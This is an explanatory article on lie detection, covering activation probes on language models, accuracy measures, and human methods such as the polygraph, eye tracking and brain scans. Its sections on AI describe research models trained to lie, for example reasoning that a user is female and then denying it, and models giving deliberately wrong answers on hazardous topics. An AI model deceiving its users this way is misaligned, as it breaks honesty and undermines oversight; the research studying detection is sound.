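# Lie detection from language model activations and from behaviour, and its accuracy and risks when used on people

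## What is a lie, and what can a lie detector measure?

Lie detection means judging from observable evidence whether a speaker believes what they say. For most of history, people did this by watching and listening. In the twentieth century, police forces and employers adopted the polygraph, a machine that records breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. Researchers later tried brain scans and software that analyses wording. They now also study lie detection in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes give answers that contradict their answers in other settings, and researchers look for signs of this in the numbers a model computes as it writes. A few people have begun to apply the same technique to humans by running a person's words through a language model and examining the numbers it computes.

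Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which no lie detector observes directly. A detector has to rely on cues, which are observable features of behaviour or language that differ, on average, between lies and truths. An average difference across a thousand speakers can be real and still be of little use for judging one of them.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

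Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to have someone else believe it. Suppose a job applicant knows she was fired from her last job but tells an interviewer that she resigned. She has lied even if the interviewer doesn't believe her. To deceive someone is to deliberately cause them to believe something false, so she has deceived the interviewer only if the interviewer believes her.

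Whether a statement is false depends only on the facts. An applicant for a sales job, asked to sell the interviewer a pen as an exercise, says the pen has been to the Moon. He knows this is false but doesn't expect anyone to believe him. Another applicant misremembers the year of his degree and gives 2019 instead of 2018, which is an honest error. A statement can also be true but misleading. An applicant who is asked whether any employer has ever fired him replies that he left his last job to look after his father. This is true, but the employer before that one fired him.

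What a detector would catch among these four answers depends on what it detects:

| Answer | Detector of falsehood | Detector of disbelief | Detector of intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie ("I resigned") | catches | catches | catches |
| Falsehood in a role-play (the pen) | catches | catches | misses |
| Honest error (the degree) | catches | misses | misses |
| Misleading truth (the father) | misses | misses | catches |

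Phoning a job applicant's former employer is often a good way to detect a false claim about past work, and it involves no psychology. Lie detectors in the usual sense try to detect belief or intent, and statements that are true but misleading are difficult for them. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) discusses an example from an American court hearing. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich". His answer was true and was not perjury, although he had also had a personal Swiss account.

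Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could still catch misleading truths if the questioner asks follow-up questions and tests the answers. A direct question ("Did you personally have an account?") leaves the speaker to either admit the truth or lie. But somebody has to think of the question. Berger also disputes that detecting falsehoods is enough, having found that detectors trained on true and false sentences often catch a model's misleading truths less reliably than its lies.

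Philosophers also disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A frightened witness may testify falsely while hoping that no one believes him, and many would still say that he lied. According to Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, reasonable definitions all require insincerity, which means that the speaker believes the statement is false, or at least doesn't believe it is true. Most research on language models doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) goes further and uses "lie" for any falsehood, because it studies sentences prepared in advance, which no model chose to write. Papers on "lie detection" may therefore measure quite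 different things.

### What detectors read

Lie detectors use four kinds of signal. The first is demeanour, which includes the face, gaze, posture and tone of voice. The second is bodily and brain activity, measured with instruments such as a polygraph or a brain scanner. The third is the words in a written statement or transcript, which software can turn into numbers by counting features such as pronouns or concrete details. The fourth and newest is a language model's activations, the numbers it computes in its layers as it processes or generates text.

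Activations can be used to detect lies by the model itself or by a person, and the two uses are easy to confuse. When the model makes the statement, its activations are part of the process that produces it, so reading them is more like scanning a speaker's brain than listening to the speaker. When a person makes the statement, the model only processes their words. The blogger philosophybear, in *lie detection and language models*, ran transcripts of people describing acquaintances through a small model and trained a classifier on its activations to pick out the insincere descriptions. This procedure doesn't measure the speaker's internal state. The text and the model together determine the activations, so two people who speak identical words produce identical activations, even if only one of them is lying. The method therefore infers lying from behaviour, as counting pronouns does. It may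 well pick up patterns that a human listener misses, but only patterns in the words.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an identifying number. As *Curved Inference* (2025) describes, the model uses this number to look up the token's starting vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens studied two models with about eight billion adjustable parameters each, whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

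The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens: in "I did not resign", it is how the vector for "resign" can come to reflect the "not". The other comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

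h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

A detector needs one vector per statement, but the model produces one per token at every layer. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used that vector. Philosophybear averaged over all the tokens at the middle layer. No layer seems to be best in general. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared a layer a fifth of the way through a model with one two-thirds of the way through, and the better choice changed from one set of lies to another.

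### How a probe works

None of the 4,096 numbers comes with the label "lie". To find out whether they contain the information in some combination, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea as a way to study what the layers of a network do. The usual choice is logistic regression:

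P(lie) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the statement's vector of activations, and w holds one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations per statement, and a probe has weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets the sum 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe rates it as probably a lie. A statement with activations (0.2, 1.4) gets the sum −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18. On a graph with the two activations as axes, the probe's boundary is a straight line with suspected lies on one side.

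Training starts with arbitrary weights and goes through statements whose labels the researchers already know, adjusting the weights to bring each probability closer to the label. If the statement at (1.5, 0.5) is a lie, the probe's probability was 0.12 too low. One step of the standard method adds 0.12 times each activation to that activation's weight and 0.12 to the constant (researchers usually scale the step down). The weights become 2.18 and −0.94, the constant becomes −0.38, and the probability rises to 0.92.

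A probe learns what to detect only from its labels. The researcher must define the property in advance, and the probe will use anything that happens to accompany it, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes in three settings that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the right answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. Each probe failed at least one of the tests.

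A probe's performance on its training statements is almost meaningless. Philosophybear had 318 statements and 4,096 weights. With so many more weights than statements, some setting of the weights will almost always separate "lies" from "truths" perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training. Berger trained on 60% of his sentences, used 20% to choose which parts of the model to read, and tested on the last 20%. Philosophybear trained on seven-eighths of the statements and tested on the remaining eighth, rotating which eighth was held out. All of one speaker's statements were kept together, so the probe was never tested on a speaker it had been trained on.

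Held-out examples from the same collection still share its topic, its setting and its way of eliciting lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also scores each probe on up to three types of lie absent from its training data, to see whether it detects lying in general. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of software that judges from people's words whether they are lying, and estimates that accuracy is up to 4.7 percentage points lower when the test statements come from a different dataset. Only 24% of the classifiers in the review had been tested this way.

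### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a detector flags every statement to which it gives a probability above 0.5, and a test of 100 lies and 100 truths comes out like this:

| | Flagged as a lie | Cleared as true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 70 | 30 |
| 100 truths | 20 | 80 |

The false positive rate, the share of honest statements that the detector flags, is 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths cleared. Here it is (70% + 80%) / 2 = 75%, and guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy is also 75% in this table, but only because lies and truths are equally common. If nine statements in ten are true, a detector that clears everything is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Loconte and colleagues estimate that real classifiers average 83.6% plain accuracy when the larger class makes up 90% of the data, which is lower than the 90% they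 would get by always choosing that class. The mix of lies and truths also affects what share of the people a detector flags have really lied.

Both measures depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would wrongly flag fewer honest speakers but miss more liars. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two truths score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible lie-truth pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because a detector can rank statements well and still have a badly placed threshold.

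A single number can make a detector look much better than it is. In one test by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe caught 76% of the lies told by a model that gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics. But its AUROC was 0.31, which means it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. Together, the two figures imply that the probe also flagged more than half of the honest answers.

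Some studies use a forced choice, in which the detector must pick the lie from two statements, exactly one of which is a lie. This needs no threshold, and if the pairs are random, its accuracy equals the AUROC. The task is easier when both statements come from the same speaker, because differences between speakers' habits of speech no longer affect the comparison. But the method relies on the guarantee that one statement is a lie. If an honest applicant makes two true statements, a forced-choice detector will always label one of them a lie.

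### Why ground truth is hard to get

All of these measures require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which statements in the test were lies, and this is rare for people. Loconte and colleagues found that 12% of 289 reports used material that anyone could fully check, such as descriptions of a video or a staged crime. In 38%, the researchers typically told participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply, although people may add invented details to true accounts and build lies from real memories. Another 26% inferred which statements were lies, for instance from judges' decisions in trials or from the impressions of human raters, who are poor at spotting lies. Researchers can least often verify real lies with something at stake, which are the kind an employer or a court would care about.

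With a language model, it is easier to check whether a statement is true, because researchers can ask about things they already know. Establishing what the model believes is harder. Hopkins and colleagues asked models each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. When another model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidates with all the background information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

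Smith and colleagues explain why a contradiction may not be a lie. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be answering by reflex, without any view about what Alice will believe. A model may also be acting. When they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a secret agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President, it added stage directions to its reply, as if writing fiction. A prompt can also apparently change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept to this and was very hard to talk out of it. This did not happen when it was told to pretend.

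Researchers differ on whether a model lies when it says something false while playing a role. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it calls the Earth flat. They use this standard because the user reads the same false claim either way. Cooney and colleagues allow that a model in such a role may sincerely adopt the belief, in which case it isn't lying. They also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and in most of them found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

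Their own remedy was to train models that state the hidden belief in their reasoning trace, the text a model produces to work through a problem before it answers, and then deny it in the answer. One such model reasons that the user is female, then tells her it has no idea what her gender is. This makes the labels much more reliable, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limitation. Anyone who confirms that a model holds the contrary belief has already detected the lie by some other method, so the test set can only contain lies that someone was able to detect.

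## How accurate are judgements from demeanour, the polygraph and brain scans?

People who watch or listen to a speaker without instruments tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards believing people.

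Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than students. Confidence was also unrelated to accuracy. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo that found no sign of unusually gifted individuals. The best individual score was about 75%, and with so many judges, guessing alone would have produced a top score at least as high.

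### Weak cues or the wrong cues?

Perhaps people look for the wrong things. People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). Or perhaps liars don't behave very differently from anyone else.

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. On average, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling. Many other behaviours had little or no connection with lying. Of the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined, only 14 differed reliably between lies and truths.

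Even those differences were small. Psychologists often express such a difference as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The largest d of the 14 was 0.55, for how direct and personal the speaker's manner was, and the smallest was 0.12, for a pleasant facial expression. If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.53.

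*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested whether judges rely on the wrong cues or the cues themselves are weak, by comparing the cues that go with lying with the cues that go with being judged a liar. Speakers who seemed incompetent were much more likely to be judged liars (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect relation). Avoiding eye contact was only weakly related to being judged a liar, although people say in surveys that it is a sign of lying. The cues that swayed judges largely matched the cues that accompany real lies. Judges therefore fail mainly because the cues are weak, and teaching them better cues is unlikely to help much.

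These meta-analyses examined cues one at a time, but several weak cues together might be informative, which is part of the case for using software. However, the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review could often assess the speaker's whole performance, and they still averaged 54% accuracy.

Levine's truth-default theory explains the lean towards belief by proposing that people normally accept what others tell them, without considering whether it is a lie, until something triggers suspicion. They judge mainly by whether the content is plausible and coherent. This works well enough in ordinary life if most statements are honest. Experiments usually present equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine the consequences of this practice. If nine statements in ten were true, judges with the same hit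 rates would be right about 60% of the time but would still miss more than half of the lies.

In an experiment on video calls, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026, *Through the Looking-Glass*) showed 2,000 Americans six short videos each of speakers describing people they knew. Half the descriptions were dishonest. Some videos were unaltered, some had smoothed skin and a virtual background, and in others an animated avatar replaced the speaker, which removed most of the visual cues. When participants saw a mixture of the three, their average trust in the speaker fell from 0.50 for ordinary video to 0.42 for avatars, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their accuracy changed little, at 54.1% for ordinary video, 52.2% for retouched video and 53.4% for avatars.

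Participants who judged avatars relied less on gaze and more on fluency and the content of the story, and were equally accurate. Navajas Fernández and colleagues take this as evidence against cue-based accounts of lie detection, but it is fairly weak evidence because accuracy had little room to fall. Losing every useful visual cue might have lowered accuracy by no more than the three to five percentage points that the experiment could reliably detect. The fall in trust is clearer, so an applicant who appears as an avatar could make a worse impression without being any easier to judge accurately.

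### The comparison-question polygraph test

Every bodily signal that a polygraph records can change for reasons other than lying, so the examiner has to compare a person's reactions to different questions. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes the format that examiners use most.

Suppose money is missing from a shop's till. The examiner asks an employee roughly three relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money from the till?", mixed with roughly three comparison questions, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" The comparison questions are so broad that almost anyone who answers "no" is lying or at least unsure. (In another version, the examiner tells the employee to lie when answering them.) A thief should react more strongly to the questions about the till, which threaten her most,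 and an innocent employee to the comparison questions, the only ones she has reason to worry about. The examiner scores the difference and reports that the employee was deceptive or truthful, or that the result was inconclusive.

This reasoning fails if an innocent employee finds the accusation more frightening than the question about her past. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of American scientists, describes this as a serious weakness. It cites evidence that truthful people may react the way liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty.

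The committee found 52 sets of laboratory results good enough to analyse, covering 3,099 examinations. Most involved mock crimes. The median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven field studies of real investigations had a median of 0.89. The polygraph clearly performs above chance, but the results varied widely between studies. When examiners set the threshold to flag about 10% of truthful people, they caught between 43% and 100% of the liars.

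The committee believed even these figures were too high. Participants in a laboratory risk almost nothing by failing, and the tests follow a uniform procedure soon after a clear-cut event. In the field, examiners often know the evidence before they begin, and the test can influence the confession that is later used to judge whether the test was right. People can also alter their physiological responses by physical or mental means, and in some laboratory conditions liars can apparently pass this way.

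The figures also come from tests about a specific incident. Screening employees requires vaguer questions, such as whether they have ever had unauthorised foreign contacts, and an honest person may not know the right answer. The committee concluded that the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate for screening. Offenders are also so rare among the employees screened that most people who fail would be innocent.

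### The dispute since 2003

Supporters of the polygraph point to a larger body of evidence. In its own 2011 survey, the American Polygraph Association reported an accuracy of 89% for tests about one event and 85% for screening on several issues. Honts and colleagues later analysed 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. Of these datasets, 43% appeared after the committee finished collecting data. They calculated an AUROC of 0.91, even though they counted inconclusive results against the test, which the committee had not done. They found higher accuracy in field studies than in experiments, and concluded that experiments do not exaggerate how well the test works on real suspects.

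Field results can overstate the polygraph's accuracy, though, when researchers rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. Imagine that police test 100 guilty suspects with a machine that gives random results. Fifty fail, and police interrogate them until 20 confess. The other fifty pass and go home, so nobody discovers the mistakes. A researcher who studies only confirmed cases will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed the test, and will conclude that the machine is perfect. The psychologist William Iacono devised a thought experiment of this kind in 1991. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), a reply in the polygraph association's journal, objects that he seems to have started with his conclusion and chosen assumptions that would produce it.

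Real field studies are probably not as distorted as the imaginary one. But they all leave out the suspects whose guilt never came to light, and adding more such studies to a meta-analysis doesn't remove that bias. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, concluded that the quality of research had changed little since 2003 and that the error rate in real use was still unknown. Both sides have long-standing positions. Honts has researched the test since 1980, and his co-author Handler works for Converus, a company that sells a competing lie detector. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar are among the test's best-known critics. Both sides accept that the polygraph does better than chance, but they disagree about how much of its measured accuracy carries over to real use.

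Happel, Spitaletta and colleagues (2017), in *National Security and the Assessment of Individual Credibility*, observe that officials use the polygraph for many purposes, although its accuracy varies greatly from one purpose to another.

### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test uses similar instruments, but to check whether a suspect recognises details of the crime. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, give the example of a stolen gold ring. The examiner shows or names the ring among other jewellery, such as a necklace and a brooch, and records the suspect's response to each item. The ring draws the thief's attention and makes their skin sweat slightly more, because it is familiar and significant to them and the other items are unfamiliar. An innocent suspect has no reason to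 react more to the ring than to the other items.

With five items, an innocent person will still react most strongly to the ring one time in five by chance. The examiner therefore repeats the test with other details of the crime, such as the room or the tool the thief used. Guidelines require at least four details when this is the only test. An innocent person has a 1 in 625 chance of reacting most strongly to the right item all four times, provided the items are equally striking and she doesn't know the details.

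This procedure detects recognition, not lying. The suspect doesn't need to lie or even speak. A bystander who saw the theft would recognise the ring, as would an innocent suspect who had read about it in a newspaper. A thief who never looked closely at what he took might pass.

*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports a meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. The average d for skin responses was 1.55, almost three times that of the best demeanour cue. If the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. For mock crimes alone, d was 2.1, or an AUROC of about 0.93. The National Research Council had found slightly higher accuracy for the concealed information test than for comparison questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

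Many scientists prefer the concealed information test because it has a clearer rationale and a built-in control. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* contrasts it with the comparison-question test, which critics say lacks an adequate control and wrongly classifies too many truthful suspects as liars. Honts and colleagues reply that nobody has established the concealed information test's accuracy in the field, and that existing field data suggest it misses many guilty people. They add that investigators rarely have enough details that only the culprit would know. Japan is the only country where police use the test widely, and even there the number of tests, about 5,000 a year, is equal to only 0.6% of the crimes investigated. The test is nearly useless in a job interview, because an employer who suspects nothing in particular has no secret detail to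 ask about.

### Eye tracking

Converus, based in Utah, sells an automated test called EyeDetect, whose method Kircher and Raskin (2016) describe in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test*. A person reads statements on a screen, such as "I took the $20 from the secretary's purse", and answers true or false while a camera follows their eyes. The statements concern two possible offences and neutral matters. Lying should take more mental effort, which slightly widens the pupils. Liars also tend to read the incriminating statements faster, perhaps because they are trying not to hesitate. Software compares the reactions to the two offences and uses logistic regression to calculate a probability of deception.

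In mock-crime experiments with the standard procedure, the software classified about 83% of new participants correctly. It did much worse when researchers tested it on 60 employees of the US National Security Agency by asking them about minor security violations. It correctly classified 81% of the truthful employees but only half of the deceptive ones. Kircher and Raskin point out that the employees had little at stake and that the researchers had to rely on self-reports to determine who was lying.

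A field study of 154 job applicants to Mexican government agencies found a higher accuracy, 86%, but its design makes this hard to interpret. The deceptive group were applicants who had denied recent drug use and later admitted it during a polygraph test. The truthful group took a different test, about espionage and sabotage, and the researchers assumed that all of them were honest. The software may therefore have learned to tell the two tests apart as well as to tell liars from truthful applicants. The researchers also used the whole sample to help choose which eye measurements to include, which they acknowledge could have inflated the result.

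None of these studies was independent. Kircher and Raskin both have a financial interest in Converus, and according to The Intercept (2023), Kircher is its chief scientist. They acknowledge that most of the research came from one team in one laboratory, and that the test did not work for people who read poorly. The US government has since tried EyeDetect on trainees at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* quotes budget documents that call the results "mixed".

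University researchers without a product to sell have used eye tracking to test for recognition instead. Celniak and colleagues had 20 of their 39 participants break into a lecturer's office and copy exam questions. All 39 then took two concealed information tests, one with an eye tracker and one with a polygraph. The eye tracker classified 94.9% of participants correctly and the polygraph 88.2%, but the polygraph figure leaves out five people whose results were inconclusive. Counting those five as failures lowers the polygraph's accuracy to about 77%.

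Three months later, *Looking to Deceive* (Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The researchers divided 75 students in Belgrade into three groups. One committed a mock theft and tried to hide it, one only read about the theft in detail, and one knew none of the details. The software easily distinguished the students who had read the details from those who had not, but it could not distinguish the thieves from the students who knew nothing. The thieves had no training in how to beat the test and had apparently just controlled where they looked.

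Celniak and colleagues had also asked their "thieves" to avoid detection without telling them how, so the two studies' results conflict on how well eye tracking withstands ordinary evasion. The studies used different displays and software, and both had small samples. In Belgrade, the test would have flagged innocent people who had read the news as guilty and cleared the thieves.

### Voices and faces

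Voice stress analysis assumes that the strain of lying slightly changes a speaker's voice. In a study funded by the US National Institute of Justice and published in 2007, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues, who were independent of the vendors, tested two commercial programs on real lies. They asked more than 300 recently arrested people in Oklahoma about drug use and checked the answers with urine tests. The programs caught on average 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 53%, no better than people do by listening.

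Other software looks for brief facial movements that a person can't fully suppress. The developers of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border-check system, reported about 75% accuracy, but they tested it themselves, on 32 volunteers. Such software might notice movements too quick for a human observer, but the studies that DePaulo and colleagues collected give little reason to expect a reliable sign of lying in the face. In 2003, the National Research Council considered methods based on voices, faces and brain activity, and concluded that none had outperformed the polygraph.

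### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Researchers use it mainly for concealed information tests, in which they look for the P300, a rise in voltage that starts roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test* (Gamer and Berti, 2012), 20 people carried out a mock crime and were tested a week later. The skin response was stronger for central details of the crime than for peripheral ones. The P300 depended less on how thoroughly a person had taken in a detail, so it could be useful when a culprit remembers the scene only vaguely.

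A test with a strong average effect can still misjudge many people. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* also covers a later meta-analysis, which found an average effect size (d) of 1.89 for the P300, higher than for sweating, breathing or heart rate. If the responses of guilty and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, and the examiner sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, the examiner would misjudge about 17% of each group at that effect size.

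Circumstances outside the examiner's control also affect the signal. In *Emotional Arousal at Memory Encoding Enhanced P300 in the Concealed Information Test*, Osugi and Ohira (2018) showed pictures to 21 people, who then stabbed a pillow as a mock crime. Those who had seen more arousing pictures had a larger P300 when they later recognised details of the crime. A real attacker may therefore be easier to detect than a calm student, but a detection threshold chosen in the laboratory may not suit either of them.

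Countermeasures have weakened P300 tests too. According to Milosavljević and colleagues, early versions were vulnerable to people who deliberately made the irrelevant items meaningful to themselves, so researchers designed a new version to resist or detect such countermeasures.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity after a few seconds. Many early studies found that certain frontal regions were more active, on average, when people lied. Those regions are also active during other demanding tasks, so their activity doesn't show that a particular person is lying. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues published an experiment in which people in a scanner saw a series of dates and concealed which one was their birthday. The scans identified every person who was hiding the date. The researchers then taught participants to make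 imperceptible movements of a finger or toe when certain other dates appeared, which made those dates meaningful too, and accuracy fell to 33%.

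## How accurately can software detect lies from a person's words?

Researchers have spent 25 years building software that classifies people's statements as honest or deceptive from the wording alone. In 2026, Loconte and colleagues pooled the results and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%. That is well above the 54% that people achieve unaided, but much of the evidence comes from fake hotel reviews and other texts that have little in common with job or police interviews.

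### Why a lie might read differently

Several theories of verbal lie detection are based on how memory works. In their 1981 theory of Reality Monitoring, the psychologists Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of real events differ from memories of imagined ones. Someone who lived through an event saw, heard and felt it at a particular time and place, so their account should contain more of these details than an invented one.

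Criteria-Based Content Analysis began as a way to assess children's testimony in cases of alleged sexual abuse. A trained assessor scores a transcript for features that truthful witnesses are expected to include more often than lying ones, such as unexpected complications ("the door was locked, so we went round the back") and spontaneous corrections.

The verifiability approach is based on the liar's strategy instead. Liars want to sound detailed, but a checkable detail might expose them, so they may prefer "I went for a long walk by the river" to "I paid by card at the station café at ten". The assessor counts the checkable details without checking them.

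None of these features is specific to lying. A truthful person who remembers little will give a thin account, and a liar can borrow details from another occasion. The features also vary with language and culture. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews research showing that people speaking a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, so their true accounts can resemble lies. Liars say "I" less often than truthful people in individualistic cultures, but more often in collectivistic ones.

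### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose an employer asks an applicant how she left her last job, and she writes: "I resigned on Monday. I met Priya in her office at 9:30 and handed her my letter. She looked surprised."

The oldest kind of software counts features. A widely used program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) uses a dictionary to sort words into categories and reports the percentage in each. Three of the applicant's 20 words refer to herself ("I" twice and "my"), so she scores 15% for self-reference. Other software picks out names, times and places, and would find one person and two times in her statement. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) used 26 such features, which also cover length, reading difficulty and emotional tone. The statement becomes a list of 26 numbers, which a classifier can weigh as a probe weighs activations.

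A word-frequency classifier learns which words suggest lying from examples rather than from a theory. One simple version, naive Bayes, compares how often each word occurs in the lies and the truths it was trained on. For example, "Monday" might be half as common in lies as in truths, "letter" 0.8 times as common, "surprised" 1.5 times as common, and the applicant's other words equally common in both. If lies and truths are equally likely to begin with, the odds that she is lying are 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6 to 1, or a probability of about 38%. The method ignores word order unless the researcher also counts pairs or triplets of neighbouring words.

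The newest approach is to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on labelled statements. Velutharambath and colleagues added a layer that turns a pretrained model's output into a probability for each label. Training reduces a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the applicant's statement is a lie and the model gives "lie" a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.6 lowers the penalty to 0.51. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning usually alters the model's own weights, so it can change how the model processes the text as well as how it classifies it.

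### The evidence from 25 years of research

Loconte and colleagues found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers. They could pool 3,653 of these, tested on 97 datasets. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths.

That narrow interval applies only to the average. Individual results varied widely, and 99.6% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The estimates of spread in the meta-analysis imply that a classifier built in a new study with new data would have roughly a two in three chance of scoring between 54% and 88%. An employer who buys such a tool can't assume it will be right 74% of the time.

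More advanced technology made little difference. Many recent classifiers use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These classifiers were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than those using counted features, and slightly less accurate than those using plain word frequencies. Transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers when researchers had adapted them to the task. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than the simple classifiers, but researchers had mostly just prompted them for an answer.

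Whether the experiment was conducted online or in person mattered much more. The meta-analysis predicts an accuracy of 80.5% for online experiments but only 62% for in-person ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they can collect more training examples. In-person experiments are arguably closer to how a detective or employer would use the software. The 62% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 45% to 76%.

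Accuracy also depended on how researchers determined which statements were lies. Compared with studies that used fully checkable statements (only 12.46% of the reports), accuracy was 5.7 points higher when researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply, perhaps because such instructions produce unusually clear-cut lies. It was 5.2 points lower when researchers inferred whether people had lied from plausible evidence, such as a court's decision.

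For the weakest labels, such as the impressions of human raters, the predicted accuracy was 12.8%. This figure can't be taken literally, because reversing such a classifier's verdicts would make it 87.2% accurate. Loconte and colleagues explain that almost all the data with these labels came from online platforms, so their analysis couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source. The same problem may distort their other comparisons less visibly.

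The mix of topics is another reason for caution. Loconte and colleagues write that they excluded research on fake reviews, but their table lists 120 of the 289 reports under that heading and another 24 under email and text-message spam. About half of the reports therefore concern texts very unlike interview answers. They also did not test for publication bias, the tendency for good results to be published more often than bad ones, although they tried to reduce it by including preprints and every classifier in each report.

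### Shortcuts in the popular datasets

One collection of hotel reviews appears in 74 of the 289 reports. Its truthful reviews come from travel sites such as TripAdvisor, and its deceptive ones come from online workers whom researchers paid to praise or criticise hotels. A classifier can therefore score well by distinguishing hotel guests from paid workers, even if it can't detect lying. It might do much worse on a real guest who lies about the service.

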